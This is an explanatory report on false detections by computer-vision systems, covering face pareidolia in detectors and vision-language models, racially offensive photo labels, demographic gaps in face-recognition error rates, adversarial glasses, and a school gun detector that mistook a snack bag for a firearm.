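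Radar works better than lidar in fog because car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass fog droplets largely undisturbed, while lidar's much shorter light waves scatter from them much as visible light does. Both emit their own signal, so a low sun interferes with them less than with a camera. Neither can detect the colour of a traffic light, and radar is poor at finding painted lane markings. In dense fog, a car with radar might therefore avoid the lorry ahead but be unable to follow its lane. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates the weakness of cameras when it calls Tesla's camera-only system "essentially blind" in glare, fog or dust, since more than half of the contrast remains at 20 metres in the example above.

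Tesla may have better evidence than either side has published, because it sold cars with radar and then cars without it. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before or after it dropped radar in 2021. Tesla replied that it would need until 23 September to find and compile them.

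## Face detectors and face-like patterns

Face detectors in cameras and photo apps have a reputation for reporting faces that aren't there. Google's Street View automatically blurs faces to protect people's privacy, and in September 2016 it blurred the face of a cow, according to *Google street view camera blurs cow's face in Cambridge* (Cockburn, 2016). Google admitted in a statement published by KSJD (2016) that its technology had been "a little overzealous".

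Apple's iPhoto '09, a program that found and named the people in a photo library, also marked faces on objects. Gizmodo complained that it detected eyes and a nose in "any old rumpled curtain or wood grain", and Discover's *iPhoto Finds Cookie With Human Personality* shows a chocolate-chip cookie that the program marked as a face. Users collected so many of these errors that they started a Flickr group for them, and Beale recommended the group in *Things That iPhoto Thinks Are Faces*.

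Psychologists use the word pareidolia for seeing a face, or some other meaningful pattern, in something that doesn't contain one. Healthy adults and infants do it, and rhesus monkeys seem to as well. The word fits software loosely, since a detector only produces a box and a score. (Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, stretch it further, to patterns that some networks impose on pure noise, and say that this is a different kind.)

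Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Android Police (2019) lists statues and faces on book covers among the things that can cause errors in Google Photos. A user on the forum of Tonfotos, another photo app, complains that it detects dolls, birds' heads, ponytails and the backs of people's heads as faces. These reports show that such errors happen, but they don't give an error rate, because people post the funny ones and nobody counts the photos the app handled correctly.

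Urban Honking's *Machine Pareidolia* (2012) ran a program called FaceTracker on 681 photographs from a Flickr group for objects that look like faces. The program found a face in only 50 of them, about 7%. Some of these detections matched the faces that people saw, and some matched only partly, with a nose where a person would put the mouth. Others were somewhere else entirely, often on a blank-looking stretch of wall.

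### How rectangles pass for a face

Many older detectors used a method that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. *Faces in Places* ('t Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser, 2011) calls it arguably the most widespread method in products such as digital cameras. The method slides square windows of many sizes across the picture and decides at each position whether the window contains a face.

The decision depends on simple filters made of rectangles. Each filter adds up the brightness in one area and subtracts the brightness in a neighbouring area. The main one in a common version of the software responds to a dark strip between two lighter ones. On a face, the dark strip is roughly the eyes, and the lighter strips are the forehead and cheeks. If the forehead has an average brightness of 170, the eye strip 90 and the cheeks 150, the two light strips average 160 and the filter gives the difference,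 70. A dark gap between two pale planks can have the same averages and also give 70. The filter keeps only totals, so it can't distinguish a pair of eyes from a single dark bar, and it ignores colour.

A single filter would accept far too many non-faces, so Viola and Jones arranged many filters in stages and had the detector drop a window as soon as it failed a stage. Suppose there are 20 stages, each of which passes 99.9% of faces and half of everything else. If the stages are independent, about 98% of faces and one non-face in a million pass all 20. A 640 by 480 photograph contains about 282,000 positions for a window 24 pixels square, so the detector would still report about one false face for every four photographs, before counting larger windows.

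The usual settings made this worse. 't Hart and colleagues describe the detector's default configuration as rather liberal, with many more false positives than missed faces. That can be sensible for a camera, where a stray box on the screen is less annoying than an out-of-focus face. Eden (2014), in *Pareidolia and Computer Vision*, ran OpenCV, a free software library that includes a Viola-Jones detector, on artworks from Britain's Tate Gallery. He was surprised by how well it found faces in very different styles of art, but it also marked objects as faces, including a window pane.

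't Hart and colleagues tested whether the same patterns fool people. They ran the detector on videos filmed from a walker's point of view, then took 50 real faces, 50 false faces that it had detected and 50 matched patches that it had correctly rejected. Eight people saw pairs of these for 20 milliseconds and had to move their eyes towards the face. When neither picture contained a face, they chose the false face 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The effect is small, but all eight people showed it. Turning a false face on its side made people less likely to choose it, which suggests that the arrangement of light and dark mattered, not just overall contrast.

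The team then repeated the first test with eight new people, who pressed a button instead of moving their eyes. They chose the false faces 51.8% of the time, which the team could not distinguish from guessing. The authors conclude that people share the detector's errors only in a fast, early stage of vision. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks, because the button results varied so much between people that their 95% interval, about 46% to 57%, includes the 55.5% from the first test. The authors also say that none of the false faces would fool a person who had time to look.

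### Five thousand faces in things

Newer detectors learn their features from huge collections of faces instead of using fixed rectangles. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one of them detects the illusory faces that people see in objects. It mostly doesn't, which counts against the popular idea that machines share this human tendency.

The team searched a public collection of web images with phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed pictures that contained real human or animal faces. From about 20,000 candidates, the team drew 5,000 images with a box around each illusory face, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI pareidolia*. Hamilton's mother, a retired banker, did much of the labelling. She rated 69% of the faces as easy to spot. About a quarter looked most like a human, 21% like an animal and 21% like a cartoon character. She judged 53% to be deliberate,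 so more than half of the collection may be objects made to look like faces rather than accidental patterns in materials such as wood grain or burnt toast.

The detector was RetinaFace, in a small version built on the MobileNet network and a larger one built on ResNet50. Both had been trained on WIDER FACE, a standard collection of 32,203 photographs with almost 400,000 human faces. The team trained copies of each version for ten more rounds on different material, mixing in some of the original photographs to preserve the detector's ability to detect human faces. They then measured average precision on illusory faces not used in training.

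| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The second row is the fair baseline because those copies had the same amount of extra training as the ones below it. Hamilton and colleagues report that the detectors trained only on human faces drew few boxes on these images, which suggests that their low average precision comes mostly from missed faces rather than stray boxes. A later study by Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, supports this. They cropped the pictures to the illusory faces, and RetinaFace detected a face in only about 1% of the crops.

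Even apart from the difference in software, FaceTracker's result is compatible with the iPhoto stories, because the Flickr group collected whatever the program marked, however odd, while Hamilton's team collected whatever people found face-like. A detector can miss nearly all of the faces that people see in objects, as FaceTracker did, and still make many mistakes of its own.

Training the detectors on photographs of animal faces from 334 species made them much better at finding faces in objects, even though the photographs included no illusory faces. Blurring, noise and other distortions of the human photographs helped only slightly or not at all. Hamilton and colleagues say that animal faces close about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. That is right for the ResNet50 version, which scores 3.6% with human faces, 15.4% with animal faces and 27.1%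 with illusory faces. The MobileNet version closes only 29% of the gap, gaining 6.9 of a possible 24.1 points.

Hamilton suggests that people may see faces in things because their ancestors had to spot a lurking tiger quickly. The experiment fits this idea but is a weak test of it. Animal faces vary far more than human ones in shape and colour, so they may have taught the detector to accept a wider range of faces. Photographs of masks or cartoons, which the team didn't try, might have worked as well. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, favour a different explanation, that pareidolia arises because a visual system has to recognise both faces and ordinary objects. They trained networks on various combinations of such tasks and compared them with human behaviour and brain recordings. Both explanations could be partly right.

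*Seeing Faces in Things* notes in an appendix that its labels represent a single annotator's perspective. A second person would surely disagree with some of them, so it isn't clear how high a perfect detector would score. The score of 33.9% falls short of full agreement with the annotator, but perhaps by less when compared with how well two people would agree.

### Why moderately busy pictures work best

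People see faces in some patterns but not in others, such as a blank wall or the fine static on an old television. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model in which a face appears when the right features happen to fall in the right places.

Suppose a face is divided into four regions, one each for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. Features of each kind are scattered over the picture at random, with an average of λ (lambda) of each kind per region. For the pattern to look like a face, each region must contain exactly one feature of the correct kind and none of the other three.

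For features scattered at random in this way, the chance that a region contains exactly one of a given kind is λe^(−λ), and the chance that it contains none is e^(−λ). One region therefore comes out right with probability

λe^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = λe^(−4λ)

All four regions have to come out right, so

chance of a face = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The paper's general formula omits the correct feature's own factor of e^(−λ), so it would give λ⁴e^(−12λ) here. But the paper's worked example for two eyes, a nose and a mouth is correct.

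The λ⁴ factor makes faces more likely as features become more common, while the e^(−16λ) factor makes them less likely because stray features spoil the pattern. The two effects balance where the slope of the logarithm, 4 ln λ − 16λ, is zero. That slope is 4/λ − 16, so λ = 1/4. With four kinds of feature, this means an average of one feature per region, which makes sense because a face needs exactly one in each.

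| Average number of each kind per region (λ) | Illusory faces per 100,000 places |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Even at the peak, the chance at one place and one size is only about 7 in 100,000, but a picture has many places and sizes. With 10,000 independent places, a picture at the peak would have about a 51% chance of containing at least one face, compared with about 0.1% at λ = 1.

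Real objects probably produce more faces than this, because their features aren't arranged at random. Taps, headlamps and the holes in an electrical socket come in matching side-by-side pairs that resemble eyes. The model also assumes that the layout is essential, but some evidence from monkeys complicates that assumption. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports recordings from brain areas that respond to faces. The cells responded more to objects with illusory faces than to similar objects without them, and breaking up the face-like layout did not eliminate the difference. But the cells' activity poorly predicted how face-like people found each picture, so layout may still matter for what people consciously see.

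Hamilton's team also built a model that compares the whole picture with a template. It represents a picture as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. A picture with too few patterns can't form a convincing face, but with too many, it becomes extremely unlikely that all of them match the template at once. This model therefore also predicts a peak at an intermediate number of patterns.

To test the prediction, the team made random images that ranged from soft blotches to fine grain. Fourteen people each viewed 90 images three times and counted the faces, from zero to nine or more. They reported the most faces at a medium level of detail. Two groups of seven people viewed different sets of images and gave similar results, so the peak did not come from a few unusual images. People also looked at the finest-grained images for a while before answering, which suggests that they hadn't given up.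 The fine-tuned detectors showed a similar peak on 5,000 random images when the team counted every face with a score above 0.1. A Viola-Jones detector also showed a similar peak.

This agreement supports the general idea more than the details of either model. Neither blotches a quarter the size of the screen nor fine static can form a face, so almost any reasonable theory would predict a peak somewhere in the middle. A stronger test would measure λ in the images and check whether the peak occurs where the formula predicts.

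### Asking a model what kind of face it is

Chen and colleagues gave the same collection of illusory faces to newer kinds of model, including vision-language models. Annotators had judged 3,408 of the 4,522 labelled faces to be something other than human, such as an animal or a cartoon. The models had to choose between the labels human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. In the main test, the instructions described the first four as kinds of face, so "human" meant "a human face".

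If a model labels a picture "human" because of the face-like pattern, it should do so less often when the pattern is gone. To test this, the team made three comparison pictures for each of 400 non-human faces: the face cut into an 8 by 8 grid with the tiles shuffled, a patch from elsewhere in the photograph, and a square filled with the face's average colour. The table shows the share of each type that the models labelled human.

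| Model | Illusory face | Shuffled tiles | Background patch | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 51.5% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8% | 86.0% | 28.2% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8% | 86.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL look alike in the first column, but LLaVA-1.5 responds to the face, while Qwen2-VL answers "human" about as often for a random bit of background and every time for a plain square. When the team asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of these squares in its own words, it described a person in all 20, and it did the same when given no picture at all. Many of Qwen2-VL's answers are therefore not evidence of pareidolia, because the model gives a stock answer when the picture contains little information.

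CLIP matches a picture to the closest of several short texts. It has a version of the teapot problem described earlier, because "none of the above" doesn't describe anything a picture could show. When the team used several texts for each label, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the smaller version of CLIP switched to "other" for most of the shuffled pictures. It then classified 36.2% of the illusory faces as human, but only 22.0% of the shuffled pictures.

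The wording of the instructions had just as large an effect on LLaVA-1.5. When they gave only the names of the five labels, the model called 11% of the illusory faces human. The figure rose to 96.2% when the instructions included a warning that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and extended "human" to cover human-like patterns. Some of that rise is legitimate, since the wider definition covers more pictures. But LLaVA-1.5 then also called every plain square human, which is wrong under either definition.

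SmolVLM treated these pictures most like people do. It called nearly all real faces human and put almost nine in ten illusory ones under "other". It is about the same size as Qwen2-VL, so size doesn't explain the difference between the two. All of these models are small and openly available, and some are several years old. The largest current systems may do much better. The test uses only a model's answers, so anyone with access to those systems could run it.

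### When a false face matters

Whether a detector should react to a face-like pattern in a curtain depends on how the detection is used. Google Street View blurs the faces it detects. Blurring a cow by mistake does almost no harm, whereas leaving a person unblurred takes away some of their privacy, so Google has good reason to blur too much. Mistaken blurring isn't entirely harmless, though, because Google says that its blurring is permanent.

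A simple calculation shows how far to go. Let p be the chance that a marked patch is a real face. Blurring is worthwhile if

p × cost of exposing a face > (1 − p) × cost of a needless blur

If exposing a face is 100 times as bad as a needless blur, the system should blur anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a face. In a photo app, missing a relative's face and prompting the user about a cookie might be equally annoying, in which case the app should prompt only when the chance is above 50%. Both thresholds are right only if the detector's scores match the real probabilities, which they may not for an odd pattern in wood grain.

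In a photo app, a false face can also cause errors in later steps. Google describes three steps in Google Photos: detecting faces, turning each into a set of numbers, and grouping the ones that are probably the same person. If a statue is detected as a face, the later steps process it like any other face, and it may end up in a friend's album. Google can catch some of these errors by asking users. Android Police (2019) reported in April that Google had begun to ask users to confirm uncertain matches in the app. By September, Google was also asking users why they removed a picture from an album. Asking is a good compromise when a mistake does little harm and the user is there to answer, but Google can't ask someone about each of Street View's billions of images.

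Some false face detections are a side effect of features that users want. Google Photos began grouping pictures of cats and dogs in October 2017, according to MacRumors' *Face Detection in Google Photos App Now Recognizes Cats and Dogs* (2017). If its detector behaves like RetinaFace, learning animal faces will also have made it more likely to find faces in furniture. A company could limit this by training on pictures like Hamilton's with the faces labelled as background. MIT CSAIL says the research could be used to reduce false positives, but the published experiments trained detectors to find these faces, not to ignore them.

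It is less obvious what counts as an error when a detector finds faces in drawings and statues. In 2021, the American writer Kleon pointed his iPhone at comic strips, and the camera picked out some of the drawn faces, including some he had expected it to miss. A reader who wants the camera to focus on the page might welcome such detections, but someone who has to dismiss 40 marble statues of emperors from a list of possible relatives would not. Designers might want a detector that finds as many illusory faces as people do, and Hamilton suggests using one to make a toy look friendlier or to check that a medical device doesn't look threatening.

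A wrong answer matters more when software uses it to decide whether a person is present. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such a model on pictures with no face in them, including a plain square. The test has to use the product's exact wording, because Qwen2-VL called none of the plain squares human when given only the label names, but called all of them human when the instructions described the labels as kinds of face.

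## People mislabelled by photo apps and misidentified by face recognition

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, which had launched the month before. The app had begun sorting them into categories and had correctly labelled his brother's graduation, but it labelled a series of pictures of Alciné and a friend at a concert, both Black, as "Gorillas". In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, Alciné pointed out that people have long used such words to demean Black people, which makes this error far worse than detecting a face in a cookie.

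Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google said it was "appalled", and Zunger called the label "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

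Eight years later, reporters for The New York Times checked whether it had. They collected 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and searched them with four companies' apps (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023).

| App | Search for gorillas | Searches for other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing | Found most of them |
| Apple Photos | Only pictures containing the word, such as Gorilla Tape | Found most of them |
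| Amazon Photos | A mixture of primates | Similarly over-inclusive |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing | Nothing |

Google Photos also returned nothing for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys, though it could find lemurs. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had blocked these labels because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, but its app found lemurs and other animals while missing most primates, which strongly suggests that Apple had blocked them too. OneDrive's failure to find gorillas is only weak evidence of a block, since it found no animals at all.

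How the apps behave now is less clear. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated web page, claims that Google's block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but it describes no test. Selier (2024), in *Ask Photos*, announced an experimental Google Photos search, built on Gemini models, that lets people ask for pictures in their own words. Such a search need not rely on a fixed list of labels, so a block written for the old list might not apply.

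### What removing a label does

Removing a label changes what the app displays but doesn't improve the model. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a person raw scores of 3.0 for gorilla, 2.0 for chimpanzee, 1.5 for person and −1.0 for dog. The softmax formula described earlier turns these scores into percentages, and removing a label divides its percentage among the others.

| Labels on the list | Gorilla | Chimpanzee | Person | Dog |
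|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 62% | 23% | 14% | 1% |
| Gorilla deleted | | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Gorilla and chimpanzee deleted | | | 92% | 8% |

Deleting only "gorilla" would replace one insult with another, which may be why Google's block covers other primates too. Deleting both primate labels gives the right answer here, but it can mislabel photographs of real gorillas. One might score 6.0, 4.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and with the first two labels gone, the classifier would label it a person with a score of 88%. It is safer to keep every label in the calculation and show nothing when a blocked one scores highest. Google hasn't published which method it uses.

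Hiding the label prevents the worst harm immediately and with little effort. But Alciné's concert pictures would still lack the label "person", so he might not find them when he searched for people. Hiding labels also affects only the blocked words, and only in that app. Years later, during internal testing, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, a person familiar with the incident told The New York Times. Google fixed that problem before customers had access to the product.

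Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the 2015 incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argues that few people need to search for gorillas, while a single repeat of the error would do serious harm. The scale of Photos supports her argument. Google says nearly half a billion people use search in Photos every month. If each had 1,000 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce about 500 such labels. Google would need to test about three billion pictures without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

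So Google may have largely repaired its model and still have had good reason to keep the block. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a picture, it did not name the animal but displayed photographs of other gorillas. This is some evidence of a repair, since it suggests Google's software could recognise gorillas, but it doesn't show how often the software would confuse people with them. The block prevents users from checking this. Google could let outsiders check by publishing the hidden labels' error rates for each skin tone, without showing the labels to anyone.

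### What is known about the cause

Facebook made a similar error in 2021. People who had watched a Daily Mail video featuring Black men got an automated prompt asking if they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates", according to The New York Times' *Facebook Apologizes After A.I. Puts 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021). Facebook apologised for "an unacceptable error". Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reported that the company switched off the whole topic recommendation feature while it investigated.

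Neither company published a full analysis. The best evidence about Google's error comes from two former employees who worked on the technology. They told The New York Times that the training images included too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch, but they gave no figures. Too few examples would explain why the model was poor at recognising Black people as people, but not fully why "gorilla" scored highest. The usual suggestion, that the network relied too much on dark colour, is an inference. According to Gephardt Daily's *Google Apologizes for Photo App that Tagged Black Couple as ‘Gorillas’*, Zunger wrote at the time about work on both "linguistics and image recognition", so Google evidently also saw a problem in how the app used words.

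Less is known about Facebook's case. A video's topic could come from its images, its caption or the habits of the people who watch it. The images are the most likely source, given the nature of the error, but the accounts published at the time don't confirm this.

In reply to questions about later cases of biased labels, a Google director told AlgorithmWatch that an accurate model "may learn or even amplify" biases in its data (*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*). That is true of machine learning in general, but it doesn't identify what went wrong in any one product.

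### Error rates by group

Controlled tests give better evidence than these incidents about whether errors fall unevenly. The well-known *Gender Shades* (2018) tested software for gender classification, which guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, unlike face recognition, which tries to identify the person. The software did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Microsoft, whose software was among those tested, then balanced its training data and quickly did much better on Black women. This improvement supports the former Google employees' explanation, at least by analogy.

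The main evidence on face recognisers comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that companies submit. In the tests described in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each program compares pairs of good portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. A false match occurs when the program scores a pair above its threshold and so treats the two people as one. NIST sets each program's threshold to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall.

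The Federation of American Scientists calculated averages for the ten best programs from NIST's March 2025 data. False matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. In the best program, the false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

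That last contrast, a factor of 358, is the most striking, but it compares two narrow groups, and small groups give noisy estimates. The factor of 23 is more reliable because it covers all ages and both sexes, though photographs from different countries can also differ in their cameras, lighting and labelling errors. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups is only a factor of about 1.5 in practice. He may have data that NIST lacks, but he has a commercial interest in a low figure, and a figure given in conversation is weaker evidence than a published test.

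Missed matches, where a program fails to connect two photographs of the same person, vary much less between groups. They depend heavily on image quality. NIST gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark skin.

Unbalanced training data probably accounts for part of the gap in false matches. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Most programs produced more false matches for East Asian faces, but some developed in China reversed this pattern, presumably because they were trained on more East Asian faces. But the Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which gaps between races and between men and women remained after researchers balanced the images. Its own comparison of successive programs from eight companies found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One had narrowed the gaps by region,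 sex and age, while SenseTime's had widened.

### From one comparison to a search

A police search compares a suspect's face with everyone in a database, rather than with one stored face as a phone does. In a simple model that NIST applies to most face recognition programs, the chance of at least one false match has the same formula as the chance of a false road sign, 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, where m is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of people in the database.

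*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, gives one program's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. The program falsely matched two Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. If everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the man in the search photo, the formula gives these chances of a false match.

| People in the database | Polish men | Ghanaian men |
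|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 99.8% |

Raising the threshold would reduce all of these, though it usually also means more missed matches. But a police force would normally have to use one threshold for everyone.

The measured gap between groups also depends on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false alarms as searches for Eastern European women. In another example, searches for West African women produced 19 times as many. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If people are mostly mistaken for others in their own group, adjusting for these numbers lowers the first ratio to roughly 60 and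 raises the second to roughly 50. NIST warns against applying the raw figures to other databases. In a third example, no gap was larger than a factor of three.

These tests use good photographs, but police often have bad ones. Grother shows that when face images are shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels, a recogniser can give two different people a high similarity score. Faces this hard to make out are so unlike the recogniser's training images that they can produce a false match instead of no match. Grother advises keeping such images out of the network.

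By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police made that error much worse by acting on it without good corroborating evidence and by steering the victim towards identifying Gatlin. In another case, a detective had a photo that was too poor to search with. He thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he used a picture of Harrelson instead, which would have been a mistake even with a perfectly accurate recogniser.

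### A businesswoman on the side of a bus

In November 2018 a face recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly flagged Dong Mingzhu, chair of the appliance maker Gree Electric, for jaywalking. Cameras at the crossing detected people who walked against the lights, and a large roadside screen displayed the offenders. The camera had picked up Dong's face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus, according to South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. Engadget (2018) reported that the screen showed her government ID number and her name, with the wrong surname.

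Apart from the surname, the system detected and identified the face correctly. Its mistake was to treat a picture of a person as a pedestrian, much as a Tesla treated a stop sign on a billboard as a real one. The setting made this more likely, because buses drive through a crossing while the pedestrian light is red, which is when the system checks for offenders.

The police admitted the mistake and deleted the offence. According to Tang (2018), they said they had upgraded the technology to prevent similar problems. Engadget quotes them as aiming to "reduce the false recognition rate" but notes that it was unclear what they had done. A stricter matching threshold would be the wrong remedy, because a sharp advertising portrait of Dong should match her stored photo very well, perhaps better than a blurred picture of a real jaywalker would match theirs. The system needed to check whether the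 face belonged to a person on foot, for example by detecting a body below it or checking whether it moved at exactly the speed of the bus.

### Printed glasses

The bus fooled the Ningbo system by accident, but in 2016 Sharif and colleagues misled face recognisers on purpose with patterned glasses frames. They used a computer to search for colours that would make the recogniser give a wrong answer, much as Eykholt's team later did for stickers on stop signs. They then printed the best design, cut it out and stuck it onto real glasses, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). Such an attack can aim to stop the system from recognising the wearer or to make it identify the wearer as someone else. In the best-known example, the system identified a wearer as the film star Milla Jovovich.

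*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the main target as a 39-layer research network, and the researchers optimised the frames against that kind of model. The result showed that a small printed pattern could still work when worn and photographed, but not that it would work at a border gate.

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, reports that flat printed accessories are less effective against commercial systems, and that checks for fake faces can detect them. Wang's team similarly found that stickers mostly failed on commercial cars. But the survey also describes more elaborate three-dimensional attacks that got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

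Sharif's team acknowledged that the original frames were also conspicuous, and later trained a system on pictures of real glasses so that its designs would look more ordinary. Looking conspicuous matters most where a guard stands beside the camera, since someone in garish glasses might get past the software but still attract the guard's attention.

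## A snack bag reported as a gun

Schools that use software to look for guns in camera footage rely on people to catch its mistakes. On 20 October 2025, the software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a snack bag as a gun. Officials caught the mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps.

The software is an object detector for firearms that runs on a school's existing security cameras. Its maker, Omnilert, has supplied it to Baltimore County's schools since 2023, and every school in the district had it by spring 2024.

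### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice and had a bag of Cool Ranch Doritos from his coach. The table follows the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. Added details of the reviews and the dispatch come from the students' later legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The number of recipients comes from a state investigation covered by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

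| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | The detector flags Allen, and Omnilert's own reviewers approve the alert |
| 7:04 | The alert goes to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
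| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The complaint alleges that at least six police cars came, that many of the officers had their guns drawn, and that they handcuffed and searched all four students. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead reports that officers detained four students and searched one. The officers found no gun.

Ten members of the police department received the software's alert, but the patrol cars came because the principal reported it. The Guardian's *US student handcuffed after AI system apparently mistook bag of chips* (2025) instead opens by saying that the software itself called the police.

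### The bag or the hand

Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the odd lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* (2025). But Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, concluded in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. The Banner reports that in the image he was holding an unidentified item near his hip, and that it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

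The two explanations give the same account of the hand but different accounts of the bag. A detector that relied heavily on an object's outline and its position in a hand could make this error with many small objects. Without a test, both explanations are only interpretations of a picture. Omnilert could test them by painting the bag out of the image, or changing its colour, and running the detector again.

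People also disagreed about the picture. Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun, and its reviewers passed it on within seconds. According to the complaint, the three officials recognised a bag of crisps. The image may have been ambiguous, but reviewers are also more likely to see a gun when software has already flagged one.

Reviewers at VOLT, a rival company, watch a few seconds before and after the flagged moment, according to Education Week (2025). A few extra seconds of footage from Kenwood might have helped by showing Allen eating.

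Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias in the software and noted that it doesn't consider a person's race or gender. That is weak reassurance, because NIST found large differences in false match rates between groups for face recognisers, which needn't use race as an input either. A proper test would compare false alert rates for students of different races in similar scenes. The Kenwood case is only one alert, so it can't settle the question. Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

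A similar error did little harm in October 2020, when the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match with an automated camera. The camera was supposed to follow the ball but repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head, presumably because it was also round and pale, and viewers missed some of the play. Nobody had to approve the camera's movements in advance, because the worst likely result was that viewers would be annoyed.

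### Why nearly every alert is false

Real guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a district has 7,000 cameras, and the detector takes 1,000 independent looks a day through each. That makes about 2.56 billion looks a year. If one look in ten million gives a false alarm, there are about 255 false alarms a year. Suppose also that one real gun appears each year and the detector always catches it. Then

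share of alerts that are real = real guns caught ÷ (real guns caught + false alarms) = 1 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.4%

Halving the error rate would raise this share to only about 0.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could make only one mistake in every 2.56 billion looks.

The district's actual record is similar, though nobody has published the inputs needed for the same calculation. The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, claims there are 12 false positives a day in the county, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. That would be nearly 4,400 a year, about 17 times as many as in the example. But the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so even Engel's figure means only about one false alert per camera every two years.

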